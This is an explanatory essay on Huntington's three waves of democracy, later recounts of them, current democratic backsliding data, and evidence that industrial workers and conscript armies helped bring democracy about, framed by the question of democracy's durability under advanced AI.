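# Huntington's waves of democracy and whether democracy can last under advanced AI

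## What did Huntington mean by waves of democracy?

Since the 1820s democracy has spread around the world in bursts, and twice it lost much of what it had gained. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now use this history to ask whether democracy would last if rulers no longer needed ordinary people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. How much they can learn from it depends on why democracies appeared and disappeared.

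The best-known account comes from the American political scientist Samuel Huntington. His article *Democracy's Third Wave* (1991), drawn from his book *The Third Wave* (1991), divides the history of democracy into three waves of democratization and two reverse waves. The book, as quoted by the sociologist Charles Kurzman in *Waves of Democratization* (1998), defines a wave as a group of transitions from nondemocratic to democratic regimes, within some period, that significantly outnumber the transitions in the opposite direction. In a reverse wave, transitions away from democracy outnumber transitions toward it. A wave can therefore continue while some countries lose their democracy.

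Huntington classified each country as either a democracy or not. His main test was whether parties competed openly and fairly for votes, without the government harassing the opposition. Enough people also had to be able to vote. According to Kurzman, the book's threshold was half of adult men for the nineteenth century and virtually all adults for the twentieth. Huntington used a yes-or-no definition mostly because it was practical for studying moves from one kind of regime to the other, but he did allow for a few "semidemocracies", such as Greece between 1915 and 1936.

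| Period | Dates | Democracies at the peak or low point | Share of all states |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 1820s–1926 | 29 | 45.3% (1922) |
| First reverse wave | 1922–42 | 12 | 19.7% (1942) |
| Second wave | 1943–62 | 36 | 32.4% (1962) |
| Second reverse wave | 1960–75 | 30 | 24.6% (1973) |
| Third wave | from 1974 | 58 or 59 in 1990, after at least 30 transitions | 45.4% (1990) |

The first wave began when the United States gave the vote to a large proportion of its men. It overlaps with the first reverse wave because Huntington dated the reverse wave from Mussolini's rise to power in Italy in 1922, when other countries were still democratizing. The Allied victory in the Second World War set off the second wave, and Portugal's 1974 revolution set off the third. Of the 30 countries that democratized in the third wave between 1974 and 1990, 23 had some earlier experience of democracy.

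### What drove the waves

Huntington named five causes of the third wave. The first was that authoritarian governments had trouble justifying their rule. Democratic values were widely accepted, so dictatorships had to justify themselves by their results, and they could not do so after economic or sometimes military failure. The second was the global economic growth of the 1960s, which raised living standards, spread education and greatly enlarged the urban middle class.

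After the Second Vatican Council, national Catholic churches that had defended the established order began to oppose authoritarian rule, and roughly three-quarters of the countries that became democratic between 1974 and 1989 were predominantly Catholic. Outside powers also changed their policies. Greece, Spain and Portugal had to be democratic to gain the economic benefits of joining the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. The United States promoted democracy abroad, and the Soviet Union gave up its control of Eastern Europe.

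The last cause was "snowballing", his term for the effect of one country's transition on the next. Mobutu Sese Seko, the ruler of Zaire, was horrified by televised pictures of a firing squad executing his friend Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian dictator. A few months later he announced that two parties besides his own could compete in elections.

By 1990, Huntington thought, several of these forces had largely spent themselves. Most Catholic countries had already democratized or liberalized, and so had most of the countries that Washington could easily influence. Snowballing could not do the job alone in a country without favorable conditions at home. That left economic development. He called poverty probably the principal obstacle to democracy and expected most transitions in a middle band of national income, because poor countries seldom democratize and most rich ones already have. (He treated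 oil exporters as a harder case, since oil strengthens the state bureaucracy.)

Huntington's five causes of the third wave do not include mass armies or the bargaining power of workers. Labor enters only indirectly, through economic growth, education and the urban middle class. *The Third Wave* discusses soldiers in a later section, "The Praetorian Problem", as a danger to new democracies. Anyone who argues that democracy rested on rulers' need for workers and conscripts therefore has to get the evidence from other scholars. The omission is only weak evidence against that argument, because Huntington was explaining transitions of the 1970s and 1980s, and a cause could have mattered a great deal in 1918 without mattering in 1975.

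Huntington also listed seven factors behind the two reverse waves:

- weak democratic values among elites and the general public
- severe economic setbacks, which made authoritarian remedies more popular
- polarization, often after left-wing governments tried to bring in major reforms quickly
- the determination of conservative middle-class and upper-class groups to keep populists, leftists and the lower classes out of power
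- a breakdown of law and order through terrorism or insurgency
- intervention or conquest by an undemocratic foreign power
- snowballing in reverse, as the fall of one democracy encouraged the enemies of another

The growth of the middle class helped bring democracy about, but the middle class also helped end it when it wanted to shut poorer groups out of power. Economic growth may favor democracy on the whole, but the people it enriches do not support democracy in every conflict.

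### How democracies ended

Except in cases of foreign conquest, democracies almost always fell to people who were in power or close to it. Huntington found only one or two possible cases in which a popular vote or revolt had ended a democratic system. The overwhelming majority ended in either a military coup, in which officers threw out the elected leaders, or an executive coup, in which an elected chief executive concentrated power in his or her own hands, usually by declaring a state of emergency or martial law.

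During the first reverse wave, military coups ended democracy in Greece, Portugal, Argentina, Japan and the new states of Eastern Europe. During the second, they ended it in Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Turkey, much of Latin America and, again, Greece. Korea, India and the Philippines had executive coups in the same period, and Uruguay's civilian and military leaders ended democracy together. Civil wars ended democracy in Spain and Lebanon.

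Huntington's article gives examples but no tally, so "overwhelming majority" is his judgment of the cases. The pattern concerns who ended democracy and doesn't show that the public objected. Huntington acknowledged that the movements that set up fascist dictatorships in Germany and Italy had considerable popular backing. Still, the pattern narrows down where the danger came from. A military coup needs soldiers to carry it out, and a coup by an elected leader needs officials, police and troops to enforce an emergency decree. Any explanation of why some democracies fell and others did not should include these people's willingness to obey.

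### Two forecasts about technology

New kinds of authoritarian rule accompanied both reverse waves. Fascism differed from older dictatorships in its mass following, its ideology and its effort to control most of society. In Brazil and Argentina in the 1960s and 1970s, the military ruled as an institution and meant to stay indefinitely. Huntington expected people to keep inventing such forms. He imagined a technocratic "electronic dictatorship" that would hold power, and make its power seem legitimate, through its ability to manipulate information, the media and sophisticated means of communication. It came last in a list of possibilities that included religious fundamentalism and nationalist dictatorship, all of which he considered possible but not highly probable.

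The other forecast, near the end of the article, is broader. Huntington wrote that new forms of authoritarianism "could emerge in wealthy, information-dominated, technology-based societies". This forecast is more surprising because it conflicts with his main argument. If wealth makes democracy likely, democracy should be safest in rich societies. He did not explain how the new forms would work. The electronic dictatorship he described relies on control over what people know and believe, and does not involve machines replacing workers or soldiers. Huntington saw that technology might help authoritarian rulers, but he did not make the argument about AI and labor.

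Huntington nevertheless concluded hopefully that "Time is on the side of democracy." In the sentence just before, he wrote that economic development should gradually replace authoritarian systems with democratic ones *if* unhappy possibilities such as the new authoritarianism do not materialize. He also held that development only makes democracy possible, and that political leaders must make it real.

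In *Getting Over the Third Wave* (2024), Marc Plattner, a founding editor of the journal that published the article, traces the forecast's optimism to the beliefs that growth would continue and that growth favors democracy. He adds that Huntington, like most scholars of the time, seems to have assumed that the old Western democracies were safe. The recent decline of democracy in a number of countries has made that assumption hard to defend.

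### Do the waves survive a recount?

Huntington ended his article by claiming that each wave "advanced further and receded less" than the one before. This is right when measured by the number of democracies. The peaks rose from 29 to 36 to nearly 60, and the second reverse wave reduced the number by a net 6, compared with 17 in the first.

The last column of the table, which gives democracies as a share of all states, shows a different pattern. The share peaked at 45.3 percent in 1922 and reached only 32.4 percent in 1962, so the second wave did not advance further than the first. By 1990 the third wave had only matched the 1922 peak. The number of states had roughly doubled over that period, from 64 to 130, according to McGlinchey (2010), *A Second Look at Huntington's Third Wave Thesis*. The claim about receding less does hold, since the share fell by about 26 percentage points in the first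 reverse wave and by 8 in the second. Huntington printed the percentages in the book and noted that the third wave had not yet lifted the share above its old peak.

Sources differ slightly on Huntington's count of democracies for 1990. Kurzman reproduces it as 58, while Rowen (1995), in *The Tide Underneath the 'Third Wave'*, gives 59, which better fits Huntington's figure of 45.4 percent of 130 states. The definition of democracy affects the count far more. Diamond (1997) counted 79 democracies at the start of 1997 by a demanding standard and 118 by a looser one.

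The most damaging recount is by the political scientist Renske Doorenspleet. In *Reassessing the Three Waves of Democratization* (2000), she objected first to the treatment of voting rights. Huntington's rule that half of adult men must have the vote counts countries as democratic even if they excluded every woman. Doorenspleet required both competitive elections and near-universal suffrage. By that standard, the world had no democracies in 1890, and the long first wave shrinks to about thirty years, from 1893 to 1924. But she allowed up to a fifth of the population to be excluded, so she counted the United States as democratic from 1920, even though various devices then kept virtually all black Americans from voting.

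Her second objection concerns the share of states that were democracies. By her count, the number of democracies grew from 30 to 37 between 1957 and 1972, but their share of all states fell from about 32 percent to about 27 percent. The share fell because decolonization raised the number of independent states from 93 to 137, and most of the new states were authoritarian from the start rather than democracies that had broken down. She also set aside countries such as Norway and the Netherlands, which lost their democracy to German occupation and recovered it in 1945.

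Doorenspleet then counted only actual transitions between the two kinds of regime:

| Period | To democracy | To authoritarian rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1893–1924 | 16 | 0 |
| 1924–44 | 3 | 7 |
| 1944–57 | 15 | 3 |
| 1957–76 | 16 | 18 |
| 1976–90 | 24 | 12 |
| 1990–94 | 34 | 4 |

The second reverse wave nearly disappears in the analysis by Doorenspleet, who calls the years from 1957 to 1976 a "trendless fluctuation" and doubts that "wave" is the right word for a history with so little reversal. Huntington himself had once been close to this view. Kurzman found a 1984 article in which Huntington described the trends of the 1960s and 1970s as mixed and the net change as small.

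The net figure can also mislead. Eighteen democracies broke down in those two decades, compared with seven in the two decades before 1944. The eighteen breakdowns are the better measure of how often democracies fail, even though sixteen other countries moved toward democracy in the same period.

Kurzman found more support for Huntington's scheme when he tested it on other datasets, chiefly Polity III, which rates the political institutions of most countries year by year from 1800. With the world average for 1980 set at 100, the level of democracy was 158 in 1922, 90 in 1940, 143 in 1946, 90 in 1977 and 170 in 1994. These figures show three waves, although the second peaks far earlier than in Huntington's account. Net transitions to democracy were also higher in Huntington's wave years than in the years between, but the waves were much smaller than he had reported. Polity III shows net gains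 of 20, 18 and 9 for the three waves, compared with Huntington's 33, 40 and 33. Kurzman argues that part of the reason is that Huntington let his periods overlap. Huntington also recorded no transitions against the prevailing trend in any of the first four periods, and he counted countries such as Botswana and Fiji in the second wave, although they became independent only after it had peaked.

Kurzman's third approach was to look for groups of countries whose transitions had influenced one another. This gave eight waves, starting with the revolutions that followed the French Revolution of 1789. It also split Huntington's third wave in two, because Kurzman saw no real connection between the transitions in southern Europe and Latin America and those that followed the loosening of Soviet control. Gunitsky (2018), in *Democratic Waves in Historical Perspective*, counts thirteen. So the number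 of waves depends on how one defines a wave, and Kurzman advises choosing the definition that suits the question.

Whether waves explain anything is a harder question. Rowen thought the important change was an underlying, slow rise in income and education, which would more than make up for the setbacks. Tomini, who studies the decline of democracies, tells colleagues "don't think of a wave!", arguing that such declines deserve study whether or not they form one. Plattner would respectfully retire the emphasis on the third wave. In the best defense of waves, Gunitsky argues that outside forces, such as a shift among the great powers or a neighbor's example, keep setting off transitions in several countries at once, and that a history that treats each country separately will miss these forces.

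Randahl (2025), in *Inexorable Force or Dying Wave?*, tested whether the waves need special causes. Randahl simulated the political history of every independent state a thousand times, month by month from 1791 to 2023, using the same rules throughout. Chance determined when a country's regime changed, in which direction, and whether its neighbors followed. The simulated histories produced about as many waves as the real one. This suggests that a wave can begin and end without any change in the underlying forces that make countries more or less democratic. Apolte (2025), in *Random Walks into Democracy and Back*, goes further and argues that both the rise and the fall of democracy may be a purely random walk with no general cause.

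Randahl's result is weaker than it may sound, because the model includes a correction that keeps the simulated countries from straying unreasonably far from the historical record. Some of the resemblance is therefore built in. Randahl also claims only that a steady process is consistent with the record, which does not rule out other explanations. The model relies on countries influencing one another, so it is compatible with Huntington's idea of snowballing. But it does undermine any inference from the timing of the waves, such as the idea that a third reverse wave was due because there had already been two. Huntington made a similar point in 1991, when he wrote that the first two reverse waves could not support reliable predictions about the causes or form of another.

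## Is a third reverse wave under way, and what keeps democracies alive?

Countries becoming less democratic now outnumber those becoming more democratic, according to the two best-known yearly surveys. Researchers call such a decline backsliding, whether or not democracy ends. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries backsliding at the end of 2025 and 18 becoming more democratic. Its data come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), an international research project. *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), from the American nonprofit Freedom House, lists 54 countries that declined during 2025 and 35 that improved. It was the twentieth year in a row in which declines outnumbered improvements. The counts differ because Freedom House compares each country with the year before, while V-Dem looks for larger changes that build up over time.

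The share of people living in democracies has fallen much further than the number of democracies. V-Dem estimates that 26 percent of people live in democracies, down from 50 percent in 2005. In its press release *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025*, Freedom House reports that 21 percent live in countries it rates Free, down from 46 percent. India accounts for most of both declines because it has about 18 percent of the world's people and both organizations have downgraded it. V-Dem's figure would be about 44 percent if it still classed India as a democracy.

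Counting countries gives a milder picture. V-Dem's count of democracies peaked at 95 in 2016 and stood at 87 in 2025, when there were 92 autocracies. The net loss of 8 is slightly more than in Huntington's second reverse wave and about half the loss in his first. Democracies' share of all states fell by about 4 or 5 percentage points, much less than it fell between 1922 and 1942. So a third reverse wave seems to be under way by Huntington's definition, but it is small so far. The loss may even be smaller than the error in the count, since Nord and colleagues say the true number of democracies in 2025 could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

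### How V-Dem scores a country

V-Dem has drawn on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts, most of whom were born in or live in the main country they rate. They answer specific questions, such as how hard the government tries to censor the media, usually on a scale from 0 to 4. A statistical model combines their answers, adjusts for some experts being stricter than others, and estimates the uncertainty.

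The results feed into indices that run from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index covers the vote, the fairness of elections, whether elected officials hold power, and freedom of expression and association. The Liberal Democracy Index adds equality before the law and the ability of courts and the legislature to restrain the executive. To find backsliding, V-Dem looks for yearly drops of more than 0.01 on the electoral index that add up to more than 0.1 within several years. This rule screens out noise, but some declines only show up later. For this reason, V-Dem has raised its backsliding count for 2021 to a record 50.

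How the scores are summarized matters as much as the scoring itself. Nord and colleagues emphasize that the level of democracy for the average person is back to where it was in 1978. When averaged by country, regardless of population, it is back only to its 1995 level. In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call some of its conclusions overstated. They stand by the data, but point out that between 2024 and 2025 the average liberal democracy score fell only from 0.374 to 0.372, and that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change.

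The United States was the large exception. Its liberal score fell from 0.75 to 0.57 that year, mostly because Congress stopped holding the executive to account and media freedom declined. V-Dem now classes it as an electoral democracy rather than a liberal one. V-Dem's experts reassess most election questions only in election years, so the 2025 election score is based on the 2024 vote.

### From coups to gradual decline

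The way democracies fail has changed since Huntington described military and executive coups. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) showed that both had become rarer after the Cold War, as had crude fraud on election day. Five elected leaders suspended their constitutions outright during the 1990s, but from 2000 to 2013 it happened in only one democracy, Niger. "Promissory" coups, in which the military promises to restore democracy soon, rose from 35 percent of successful coups before 1990 to 85 percent afterward, though the coup leaders seldom kept the promise.

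Bermeo found that the executive coup has given way to what she calls executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader weakens the checks on executive power one at a time through legislation, referendums or friendly courts. In Turkey, a 2010 referendum gave the president the power to name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister more control over the judiciary, and more than 3,000 judges lost their posts within six months. In Ecuador, 82 percent of voters backed President Rafael Correa's plan for a constitutional assembly, which then sent the elected Congress into permanent recess and took over its work.

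Because each step is legal and often popular, opponents struggle to find a moment to resist. Few people will march over the rules for appointing judges. A leader who packs a court also needs the cooperation of legislators, lawyers and voters, but may not need soldiers until much later, whereas martial law requires them from the first day.

Bermeo was fairly optimistic. She argued that foreign sanctions had made coups costly, and that slow erosion leaves a democracy's defenders with time and some working institutions. Lührmann and Lindberg (2018), in *Keeping the Democratic Façade*, also thought that "panic is not warranted", since declines were mild and the share of democracies was near its record. But they were the first to argue systematically that the declines formed a wave.

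*A third wave of autocratization is here* (Lührmann and Lindberg, 2019) uses V-Dem scores to identify every substantial decline in democracy since 1900, including declines in countries that were already autocracies. It defines a wave as a period in which the number of countries backsliding rises while the number democratizing falls. The paper finds that gradual erosion by elected incumbents accounted for about 70 percent of the declines in the third wave. In the first two waves, military coups accounted for 39 percent and foreign invasions for 29 percent.

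Their definition differs from Huntington's and puts the start of the wave much earlier. Democracy Digest's *Third wave of global 'autocratization' may still be picking up* reports their start date as 1994, when democracy was still spreading quickly. In V-Dem's current data, backsliding countries did not outnumber democratizing ones until 2012. Lindberg has since become more alarmed, and in a 2026 article he judged the present wave worse than that of the 1930s in length, scope and magnitude. He was comparing declines in democracy scores, so his judgment is compatible with the small net loss of democracies.

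Coups have also come back. Freedom House counts nine African countries that have had one since 2019. V-Dem's four dissenting investigators think that attention to the United States and other prominent countries has obscured this kind of decline, which has removed elected governments in countries such as Mali, Niger and Myanmar. Any account of what protects democracy has to cover military coups as well as the gradual accumulation of power by presidents.

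This mixture strengthens the case for dropping the language of waves, as Tomini and Plattner propose. Kaufman (2025) distinguishes the erosion of new democracies in difficult settings from the more alarming strains in democracies that had seemed secure. A wave that includes both a coup in Niger and the weakening of the American Congress probably has no single cause, even if the totals are correct.

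### Are the experts too gloomy?

The American political scientists Little and Meng doubt that the world as a whole has become less democratic. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), they set aside expert opinion and looked at things anyone can check, such as how often incumbents win elections and by how much. If leaders everywhere were rigging the system, one would expect them to lose less often. The paper found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade.

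The gap has two main explanations. Leaders may be undermining democracy in ways that such indicators miss, or the experts may have become more sensitive after years of alarming news. According to *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Little and Meng are open to both but lean toward the second.

V-Dem researchers replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that any measure must balance the risk of bias against how much of democracy it covers. Nobody can count self-censorship, for example, the way they can count lost elections. In *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (2024), Freedom House's Gorokhovskaia disputed the suggestion that an American media echo chamber had swayed the organization's analysts.

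Bermeo's cases support V-Dem on this point. Correa won three elections, averaging almost 56 percent of the vote, while he dismantled the opposition's institutions. An indicator based on election results would mostly show a popular president. But this defense gets weaker with time. Erosion would be a much less serious threat if it never made incumbents harder to remove, and if it does make them harder to remove, election results should eventually show it.

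*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) reached an intermediate conclusion. It used observable facts to predict the scores that three well-known indices should have given, and found that backsliding began later and was milder than some of the indices suggest. The average level of democracy had either stayed the same or declined modestly. Freedom House's scores fitted the observable facts worst.

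The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers imply. Little and Meng accept in their rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), that backsliding and breakdown are happening in at least some countries. V-Dem's own investigators find no significant fall over the last decade in the average quality of elections among countries that still hold them. Freedom of expression and association has fallen, but it is also the hardest to measure without expert judgment. The evidence is therefore strong for serious decline in particular countries but much weaker for a steep worldwide decline.

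Experts can also disagree about a single country. In 2025, V-Dem lowered its score for the United States by 0.18 on a scale of 0 to 1, while Freedom House lowered its score by 3 points out of 100. The results differ partly because V-Dem's liberal index gives great weight to checks on the executive, but a gap this large is a reason not to rely on either figure alone.

### What predicts survival?

The best-known predictor of whether a democracy survives is income. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi, in *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997), followed 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. No democracy fell in a country with an income per person above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1975. That figure is in 1985 dollars adjusted for purchasing power, or roughly $18,000 at today's prices. Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years above that level, while 39 of the 69 below it fell.

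Rich democracies could still fail. Even if each of the 736 years were an independent test, seeing no failures would be compatible with a true risk of up to about 0.4 percent a year, or nearly one in five over half a century. Hungary is now at least one plausible exception, since it was well above the threshold when V-Dem reclassified it from a democracy to an electoral autocracy in 2018. Whether it counts as a breakdown depends on the definition, because Przeworski and his co-authors used a less demanding test of democracy, based mainly on whether a country held contested elections that the government could lose.

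Income also helps explain why so many newer democracies are in trouble. Diamond (2019) notes that by the mid-1990s most countries with favorable conditions, including at least middling income and education, had already become democracies. Waldner and Lust (2018) observe in *Unwelcome Change* that countries have been becoming democratic at lower incomes than before. One would expect these newer democracies to fail more often, and the Freedom House record broadly fits. Of the 87 countries rated Free in 2005, 76 have stayed Free. Among those rated Partly Free that year, 19 fell to Not Free, while only 9 rose to Free and remain there.

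In *How Democracies Prevail* (2021), Boese, Edgell and colleagues divide democratic survival into two stages. A democracy can avoid backsliding altogether, or it can begin to backslide and stop before it breaks down. Using V-Dem data since 1900, they found that democracies were good at avoiding backsliding, but once a decline had begun, only about one in five averted breakdown.

The two stages also had different causes. Higher income was associated with a lower chance that backsliding would start, but made no clear difference once it had. Strong courts and a longer record of democracy helped more generally. Wealth may therefore do more to prevent backsliding than to stop it, so Przeworski's threshold offers little reassurance about a rich country that has already begun to backslide.

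Democracies with a strong civil society and well-established parties were also less likely to break down, as Bernhard, Hicken and colleagues showed with V-Dem data in *Parties, Civil Society, and the Deterrence of Democratic Defection* (2020). They argue that unions, associations and parties can deter attacks on democracy by mobilizing people against them. This is the closest that research on democratic survival comes to the idea of leverage, the power ordinary people have over rulers because they can withhold work, taxes, military service or obedience. But the studies measure how well people are organized, not how much the ruler needs them.

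Luck plays some part in whether a democracy survives. *Democracy in Trouble* pairs democracies that survived an attack from their own leaders with similar ones that did not. In both groups, the leaders used much the same tactics against the media, the courts and civil society. Where democracy survived, the leaders had made serious mistakes that cost them office.

### How often do countries recover?

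Estimates of recovery range from about 20 percent to about 70 percent, which looks like a contradiction but mostly reflects different questions:

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boese and colleagues | Democracies that began to backslide, since 1900, and averted breakdown | About 20% |
| Nord and colleagues | Democracies in today's 44 declines that are still democracies | 13 of 28 (46%) |
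| Nord and colleagues | Declines in the current wave, in any kind of regime, that later reversed | About 70% |

The 46 percent survival rate overstates how often democracies survive because many of these declines are new. V-Dem identified eight of the 13 surviving cases only this year or last. Without them, 15 of 20 democracies have broken down, which is close to the rate that Boese and colleagues found. However, the list no longer includes countries that have already turned around, such as Brazil and Poland, which biases the survival rate downward.

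The 70 percent figure is based on a much easier test than averting breakdown. V-Dem calls a decline reversed, or a "U-turn", if the country starts to democratize within five years of the decline ending. That includes countries where democracy broke down first and came back later, such as Bolivia and Mauritius. It even includes Thailand, which was an autocracy before, during and after its U-turn.

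Judging by these figures, a democracy that begins to backslide will probably break down, but the breakdown is often temporary. How long the recoveries last is less certain. Zambia, for example, restored democracy in 2022 after a change of government but had slipped back below V-Dem's threshold by 2025.

Five of the ten countries now making U-turns turned back before democracy broke down: Brazil, Botswana, Guatemala, Lesotho and Poland. In all but Lesotho, the turning point was an election the incumbents lost. V-Dem's research links reversals to a combination of institutions that still restrain the leader, a united opposition backed by public protest, and early action, usually around the first election after the decline begins. All of this is easier while votes still count, so attacks on elections are more dangerous than most other kinds of backsliding.

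### Emergence and survival

Przeworski and Limongi asked separately how countries become democracies and how they stay democratic, and found that income had much more to do with staying democratic. Dictatorships did not become steadily more likely to democratize as they grew richer. They fell for many reasons, and the democracies that followed lasted if the country was rich. Carles Boix and Susan Stokes disputed the finding about transitions in *Endogenous Democratization* (2003). Using data going back to the nineteenth century, they found that development also made dictatorships more likely to democratize.

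Whoever is right about income, democracy can survive for different reasons than it emerged. Elites may have first extended the vote because they needed soldiers or feared revolt, while democracy may now depend on courts, parties and habit. If so, it could survive without its original cause. It could also now depend on something that played no part in its founding.

Studies of democratic survival cannot show whether wealth or rulers' need for ordinary people kept democracy safe, because the two have so far occurred together. Nearly all the rich democracies in these studies also depended on their citizens to do the work and pay the taxes.

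## Did democracy depend on mass labor and mass armies?

Industrial workers helped bring democracy to many countries, and some men gained the vote because their governments needed them to fight. The evidence that workers and soldiers kept democracy alive afterward is much weaker. Both claims are part of a larger body of research on why elites agreed to share power.

### What elites stand to lose

The best-known theory is by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who set it out most fully in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). Morrison (2009) explains its assumptions in *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability*. A country has a small, rich elite and a much larger group of poorer citizens. In a dictatorship, the elite controls taxes and spending and prefers not to redistribute anything. In a democracy, the citizens have that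 control, and they vote to tax incomes and share out the money.

Citizens are usually too disorganized to threaten the elite, but occasionally a crisis lets them organize and revolution becomes possible. The elite can offer them money, but it could stop paying once the threat has passed. If citizens don't believe the offer, the elite can either use force or give them the vote. The vote is a more believable promise because it lets citizens set taxes themselves in later years.

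Elites choose between repression and democracy by comparing the cost of repression with what they would lose to democratic taxation. Suppose, for illustration, that elites are 10 percent of the people and receive 50 of the country's 100 units of income. A democratic government taxes all income at 30 percent and shares the revenue equally per head. The elites pay 15 units and get back 3, a tenth of the revenue. They lose 12 units, or 24 percent of their income, so repression leaves them better off only if it costs them less than 12 units.

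The elite loses a larger share of its income when inequality is higher. That share equals the tax rate multiplied by one minus the ratio of the elite's population share to its income share, or 0.30 × (1 − 0.10/0.50) = 0.24. If the elite received only 30 of the 100 units, it would lose 20 percent. The real difference between the two cases would probably be larger, because poorer citizens in a more unequal country would vote for a higher tax.

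Ordinary people's leverage makes repression less attractive to elites. If a crackdown set off strikes that cost elites 15 units, they would lose less by giving up 12 units in tax. Repression is also riskier when conscripts might refuse to fire on a crowd.

The same reasoning applies after a country democratizes. The rich can keep paying the taxes, or they can back a coup if they expect to lose less from it. This fits Huntington's account, which lists conservative groups' determination to keep the lower classes out of power among the causes of the reverse waves.

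Earl Grey, the British prime minister behind the electoral reform of 1832, reportedly gave the theory's explanation himself, saying that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution" (von Knebel, 2026, *Tearing at the Seams?*). Von Knebel nevertheless doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason for the rise of democracy, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of leverage, because miners and railway workers can bring a country to a halt by striking.

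### Industrial workers

Factory work may have given ordinary people this power. In *Industrialization and Democracy* (2021), the political scientist Sam van Noort argues that a large manufacturing workforce makes mass protest both more likely and harder to suppress. He collected figures on manufacturing employment in 145 countries from 1845 to 2015. All the highly developed countries of the West and East Asia democratized when about 25 percent of their workers were in manufacturing. Almost no other country has reached that level without eventually becoming a well-functioning democracy.

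The relationship held when van Noort looked at changes within countries, removed worldwide trends and accounted for income and inequality. It was as strong after the Second World War as before. Manufacturing was linked both to whether countries became democratic and to whether democracies lasted, which makes this the best evidence that labor mattered for survival too.

The word "eventually" makes the 25 percent rule easier to satisfy. Germany was one of the most industrialized countries in the world when it became a dictatorship in 1933, but it does not count against the rule because democracy later returned. Van Noort's doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Political Economy of Democratization and Democratic Backsliding*, suggests that the Soviet Union and China, which look like more obvious exceptions, never reached the level of industrialization that the West, South Korea and Taiwan had before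 they democratized.

The thesis also tests whether industrialization caused democratization. Hydroelectric power came to Norway in 1892, and districts with suitable rivers then industrialized faster for reasons that had little to do with politics. Van Noort compared how members of parliament voted on extending the suffrage between 1891 and 1906, and concluded that industrialization tended to promote democratization. But Norway already had an elected parliament, so this doesn't show whether industrialization helps bring down dictatorships.

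Democracy's effect on industrialization is unlikely to explain the link. *Regimes and Industrialization* uses data spanning 200 years and finds that autocracies may have had an advantage in industrializing, partly because of their security concerns. If so, some autocrats created the workforce that later threatened them.

*We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig, 2019) provides more direct evidence. It classifies major mass protest movements between 1900 and 2006 by the social group that dominated them. Industrial workers' movements were the most likely to bring democracy. The evidence for urban middle-class movements was weaker, and peasant movements rarely led to democratic reforms. Dahlum and colleagues think workers did well because they could coordinate through unions, international labor networks and social democratic parties. The link between workers'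 movements and democracy was stronger in recent decades, so it is not limited to Europe around 1900.

Workers may also have wanted democracy more than other people did. Lacroix (2018) studied the plebiscites that Napoleon III held in France between 1852 and 1870, and estimated that doubling industrial employment in a typical department would have reduced support for his rule by 2.5 to 5 points, a small effect. But workers did not always support democracy. *Contingent Democrats* (2011) argues that support for democracy among both labor and business varied, especially in countries that industrialized late, depending on how much each group relied on the state and feared social disorder. For example, union members who owed their jobs and privileges to a dictator could lose them if he fell.

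Acemoglu and Robinson's theory has done less well in tests on the third wave. If elites resist democracy because they fear redistribution, inequality should affect whether countries democratize. Boix expected transitions where inequality is low. Acemoglu and Robinson expected them where it is intermediate, since citizens of very equal countries have little reason to revolt. *Democratization During the Third Wave* (Haggard and Kaufman 2016) reports that Boix and some others find an effect, but several studies, including Haggard and Kaufman's own, find no significant relationship. Acemoglu and Robinson gave no systematic evidence in their book and later cast doubt on the evidence themselves.

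Haggard and Kaufman also coded the third-wave transitions case by case and found that many did not come from pressure by the poor. Some rulers held elections because they hoped a little liberalization would keep them in power. Others had relied on support from the rival superpowers and lost it when the Cold War ended.

These results are compatible with those of Dahlum and colleagues. Workers' movements succeeded more often than other movements, but many countries democratized without one. The weak results on inequality are a bigger problem for Acemoglu and Robinson than for the general idea of leverage, because inequality measures how much elites have to lose but is a poor measure of how much trouble workers can cause them.

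### Votes for soldiers

In the military version of the argument, elites give soldiers the vote in return for fighting. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, start from the fact that a mass army is useful only if its conscripts fight hard. Elites can promise them a share of the country's income after the war, but may then break the promise. Giving soldiers the vote makes the promise credible, much as it does in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, except that here the elites fear a foreign enemy.

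Ticchi and Vindigni's model also implies that democracy is most likely when the foreign threat is moderate. If the threat is small, elites would rather risk defeat than make concessions. If it is very large, elites will need their soldiers again soon, so the soldiers can believe a promise of money, and elites can keep political power. This is how Ticchi and Vindigni explain Prussia, and later Germany, which developed a welfare state without becoming a democracy. The explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a state that needs soldiers can offer either votes or pensions, and the threat is hard to measure well enough to predict which.

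Several European countries adopted universal suffrage during or soon after a world war, but the timing alone doesn't show that mass armies were the cause. Ticchi and Vindigni date it to 1915 in Denmark and Norway, 1918 in Austria and Sweden, 1919 in Germany and the Netherlands, 1946 in France and Italy, and 1948 in Belgium. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands were all neutral in the First World War. They may have feared invasion and needed loyal soldiers, but they were not rewarding men who had fought. Neighboring revolutions or the example of other countries could also explain the timing.

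Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested whether conscription led governments to extend the vote, using data from countries around the world since the Napoleonic Wars. They left out years in which all men could already vote, which reduced 9,480 yearly observations to 1,371. In the remaining years, governments extended the vote to poorer men 47 times. Conscription made this more likely, but only during a war. It had no effect on votes for women, who were rarely conscripted.

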